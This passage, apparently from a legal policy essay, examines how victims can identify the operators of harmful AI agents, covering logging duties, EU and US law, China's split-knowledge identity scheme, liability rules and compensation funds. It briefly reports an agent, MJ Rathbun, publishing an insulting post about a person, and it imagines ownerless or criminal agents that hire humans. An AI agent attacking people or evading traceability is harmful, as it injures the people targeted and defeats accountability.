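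Requiring vendors to keep logs would solve a different problem. The prompt logs in that case would have been gone before the subpoenas arrived, but a duty to keep them for at least six months would have preserved them. To protect customers' privacy, the law could let vendors keep only a digital fingerprint of each answer, a short code computed from the text. A vendor could then compare the fingerprint of a published post with those in its log. This would work only if the agent published the answer unchanged, since changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint.

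Each duty would have to cover resellers and routers. Otherwise, the vendor would have verified only another company's identity. Stolen API keys would still lead to the wrong customer.

### What American and European law requires

The United States has no general duty of this kind. Model vendors and hosts, unlike banks, generally don't have to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. It had not adopted the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. California prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but an operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot, without saying who runs it.

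European law covers more of the companies involved, but it still doesn't cover most agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Its definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and MJ Rathbun's operator is probably one of them.

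Other EU laws could be more useful to a victim. One directive requires member states to make domain-name companies verify who registers a domain and answer legitimate requests for that information within 72 hours. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who use them. These rules could identify the operator of an agent that has its own domain or sells goods, but not an operator who relies on a free GitHub account.

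A broad logging duty might also be unlawful in Europe. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep data about everyone's calls and emails. In 2024 the court accepted that a country may, under strict conditions, require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses. A duty to keep the IP addresses used to log in therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge, but a duty to keep everyone's prompts probably does not.

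### China's identity schemes

China has done the most to build identity systems for agents, though largely through guidance and voluntary programmes. In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) announced a joint policy document on agents. In June, the government released seven technical documents on how agents should identify themselves and work together (Cao, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, South China Morning Post, 2026). According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), weak traceability was one of the problems officials wanted to solve. The documents are "guiding", so companies do not have to follow them. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents in major industries had received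 identity codes by late July.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs another network that registers agents and verifies their identities. One of its officials said the problem is knowing who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Trial operation began in Beijing and reached a second city, Xiamen, on 18 September, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By 9 October the institute was inviting companies, universities and individual developers to apply for access, as Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports.

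China may also impose stricter duties on platforms. *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (Stan, 2026) describes draft rules from July with heavy detection and logging requirements. If adopted, they would be more relevant to someone in Shambaugh's position than an optional identity code.

### How two agencies split the operator's identity

A separate Chinese system is meant to make operators traceable without revealing them to the websites their agents use. Its designers call the method "split-knowledge binding", because two government bodies each hold half of the link between an agent and a person. It works as follows:

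1. The operator proves their identity once, with a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a body under the national economic planning agency, a reference number for that person but not their name.
2. The operator installs software from the Center next to the agent and registers the agent's public key, a code that others can use to check its digital signature. The Center records which reference number the agent belongs to and issues it a credential.
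3. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. CNNIC holds neither half of the link.
4. When the agent contacts a service that demands accountability, it uses the credential to prove that it belongs to a verified person. The service keeps the proof but does not learn who the person is.
5. To name the operator, a legal authority must compel the Center to hand over the reference number, and then compel the ministry to match that number to a name.

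The identity service already has a legal basis in the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025. It sets up online identity numbers that correspond to real people but do not contain their details in readable form.

The split protects operators from companies and thieves, but much less from the government. A website doesn't have the operator's name, so it can't sell or leak it, and someone who broke into one agency's database couldn't link people to their agents. The designers acknowledge that both agencies belong to the same state, which can identify anyone if it has the power to compel both. No technical control blocks an improper request, and the operator isn't notified of a trace. Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no single body can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse.

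The designers also concede that abuse would be harder with a cryptographic version that kept a name unreadable until several independent parties cooperated to reveal it. But they doubt the parties would be independent, because the state would probably appoint them.

The system would make the operator easier to identify in principle but harder for a Doe plaintiff to reach through a civil subpoena. The plaintiff could get the agent's credential records from a website, but no company would have the operator's name. The plaintiff would have to persuade a court or the police to begin a trace, and it is unclear whether a Chinese authority would do that over an insulting blog post. A foreign victim would find it even harder, since no international agreement covers agent identities.

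The system is also voluntary. No Chinese law requires an operator to link an agent, and an unlinked agent can still run. If an agent does harm without presenting its credential or signing its actions, the victim needs other evidence to connect the harm to the agent.

The designers planned to launch the split-knowledge system publicly in the third quarter of 2026. There is no clear public evidence that they did, although other launches around that time could easily be mistaken for it. On 9 October, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had introduced a platform that issues agents "digital passports". That platform relies on domain names and digital certificates, and the article mentions neither the ministry nor the State Information Center. The research institute's network also has a different operator and design from the split-knowledge system.

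### The danger to lawful users

Identity records would expose people who have done nothing wrong, and both victims and the government could use those records. The four critics of US immigration enforcement who went to court over grand jury subpoenas in 2026 allege a sprawling investigation into people like them. A grand jury investigates possible crimes in secret, and prosecutors can use its subpoenas to demand subscriber records without a judge's prior approval.

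These critics are not known to have used AI agents, and the government may dispute the allegations in the case. Still, the case is a good reason to consider who else would use an identity database. If every model vendor had to keep a verified name for each customer, a critic who published through an agent would have fewer ways to stay anonymous than one who opened an ordinary account with a disposable email address.

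South Korea tried a similar policy for people in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identities of users who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The next year the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, finding no sign that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts. An identity rule for agents could work better, because one operator can run many agents and each registration would cover more activity, but the stored identities would be the same kind of target for hackers.

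Supporters could reply by proposing limits on who must register and who can see the records. A law could require a judge's order for every disclosure, including one to a prosecutor, and give the operator notice and time to object. It could also apply only to agents that spend money, contact strangers or post in public. It would then still cover the operators of shopping agents, sales bots and hobby projects like MJ Rathbun, but not people who only use an agent to organise their own files. Critics who publish through an agent would still have to register, so their main protection would be the need for a judge's order.

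An American law would be easier to defend if it kept the operator's identity confidential. A rule requiring every agent's post to show its operator's name would closely resemble the Ohio leaflet law that the Supreme Court struck down in *McIntyre*.

### Straw men

An operator could also pay someone else to register the agent. The records would lead to a real person who had little to do with the harm. The designers of the split-knowledge system expect this, because other real-name systems have produced black markets in verified accounts. Their design makes it easy, since a person who has passed the face scan once can link any number of agents. A more secure credential wouldn't prevent this, because the person registering is real and willing.

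A plaintiff is still better off finding a straw man than finding nobody. The plaintiff can question that person under oath about who paid them and how, and a law could make people liable for agents they register on someone else's behalf. Using a straw man would also expose the operator to the risk that this accomplice informs on them, as members of the group that Microsoft sued did.

The rule would therefore still reach hobbyists, businesses and careless fraudsters, who are unlikely to recruit a straw man. It would sometimes reach a more careful fraudster through the straw man, but it would do little against a criminal group that recruits poor people abroad and pays them in cash or through other intermediaries.

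### Models on the operator's own machine

Customer checks by model vendors do not affect someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home. Strict checks might even push people with something to hide toward such models. Registering the models would not help much either, because thousands of people can run copies of the same one.

A self-hosted agent still has to communicate with the outside world, however. If its operator rents a server, a duty on hosts would cover it. If the agent tries to open a bank account or buy something, the bank or shop could demand an identifier. But an identity law would not reach someone who uses a home computer and a stolen email account to send fraudulent messages, or whose agent breaks into systems without asking for access. In those cases, investigators would have to rely on the remaining account and network records, as they do now.

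### When there is no owner to find

Weinstock compares agents to dogs and wolves. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. In the Harvard Gazette interview, he calls one agent, apparently MJ Rathbun, a fox, meaning that it is not very dangerous and has no owner.

That classification seems wrong, because MJ Rathbun had an operator, who came forward. The agent was closer to a dog without a collar than to a wolf. Better records would help a victim identify an agent's operator, but they would not help if the agent had no operator.

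Weinstock thinks real wolves are possible. He imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other instructions until nobody can connect the last one to a person. He also worries about agents that people set up for a task and then forget. A forgotten agent should be easier to trace than he suggests, since someone probably still pays for its computer and model. An agent that pays its own bills with cryptocurrency would be much harder to trace.

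In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers who would be guilty if an agent organised a crime, including when its user is anonymous and their intent is unknown. He proposes strict liability, which applies regardless of intent or carelessness, for users who take commonly known risks. Developers would also be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

Strict liability for users would not identify an unknown user, but a civil version could help a Doe plaintiff get a subpoena. The plaintiff would not have to show fault, so a prima facie case would be easier to present. Once identified, the user could no longer defend the claim by saying they had ignored the agent.

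Krook is particularly interested in agents that hire people. The website RentAHuman lets agents offer jobs such as photographing a place or attending a meeting. A person who does a job for a criminal agent may be easy to find, but often won't know about the crime, and suing them may be unfair and may fail. They would be more useful as a witness, because they could say which account hired them and how it paid.

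### Making the vendor or website answer

The model vendor is an attractive defendant because it has money and a known address. But the plaintiff still has to identify the vendor and usually prove that it did something wrong. *Walters* shows how hard it can be to prove fault even when the vendor is known.

China's courts also require fault for this kind of claim. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court holds that harm alone does not make the provider of a software-based generative AI liable. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its user. Someone harmed by an agent could use that argument against a vendor whose customer cannot be found.

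The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further and makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not damage to reputation. It also excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so the volunteers behind an agent program may be exempt. A victim must still show that the product was defective, which is hard if the model did what its operator asked.

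The directive also contains a useful model for dealing with anonymity. If the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor can become liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month. Lawmakers could similarly require model vendors and hosts to identify the customer behind a harmful agent or answer the claim themselves. Vendors and hosts would then have a strong financial reason to verify customers and keep logs, but they might also refuse customers who need anonymity for good reasons.

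England already has something similar for libel. Under section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence when someone else wrote the post, but can lose it if the claimant cannot identify the author and the website mishandles a complaint. The website must try to contact the author, who has five days to respond. An author who wants to keep the post up must give the website a name and postal address, though the claimant may need a court order to get those details. If the author doesn't reply, the website must remove the post to keep its defence.

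This procedure would suit a victim who mainly wants an agent's post taken down. An operator who never checks the agent's messages would lose the post by default. In the United States, section 230 prevents a similar claim against the website unless Congress amends it. Whether section 230 also protects a vendor whose own model wrote the words is unsettled.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Drivers must carry insurance because they may injure people and be unable to pay. Lawmakers could require the same of agents' operators. The insurer would pay the victim and know who had bought the policy, so the plaintiff would have another company to subpoena. But an operator who avoids registering an agent would also avoid insuring it, and no check on software is as simple as police stopping a car without number plates.

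A compensation fund works even when nobody finds the wrongdoer. British motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of untraced drivers. The Bureau was part of the background to the hit-and-run case *Cameron*. A similar fund for agents could charge model vendors and hosts a fee in proportion to their sales.

The fund would need to decide whether an agent caused the loss, with no operator to dispute the claim. That is manageable when bank records show a theft, but harder for defamation, where the operator might have argued that the statement was true. The fund would also have to guard against people who set an agent on themselves to collect the money. The cost would fall on ordinary customers, and an anonymous operator would have no more reason than before to supervise their agent.

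| Who answers for the harm | Can they pay? | What else can they do for the victim? | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named operator | Perhaps not | Stop the agent, remove its posts and hand over its instructions | Money |
| Model vendor | Usually | Disable the account | Proof of fault; control over an agent that switches vendors |
| Website | Usually | Remove the post | Control over the agent elsewhere |
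| Insurer | Up to the policy limit | Identify the policyholder | A policy, if the operator avoided buying one |
| Compensation fund | Up to its own limits | Little | An end to the attack |

If the victim knows the operator's name, a judge can order the operator to stop every copy of the agent, whichever vendor it uses, and punish them for refusing. The victim can also demand the messages that show whether the operator ordered the attack. None of the substitutes fully provides either. But a hobbyist may not be able to pay a judgment, and a victim who has lost their savings may be better off with a payment from a fund than with the operator's name.
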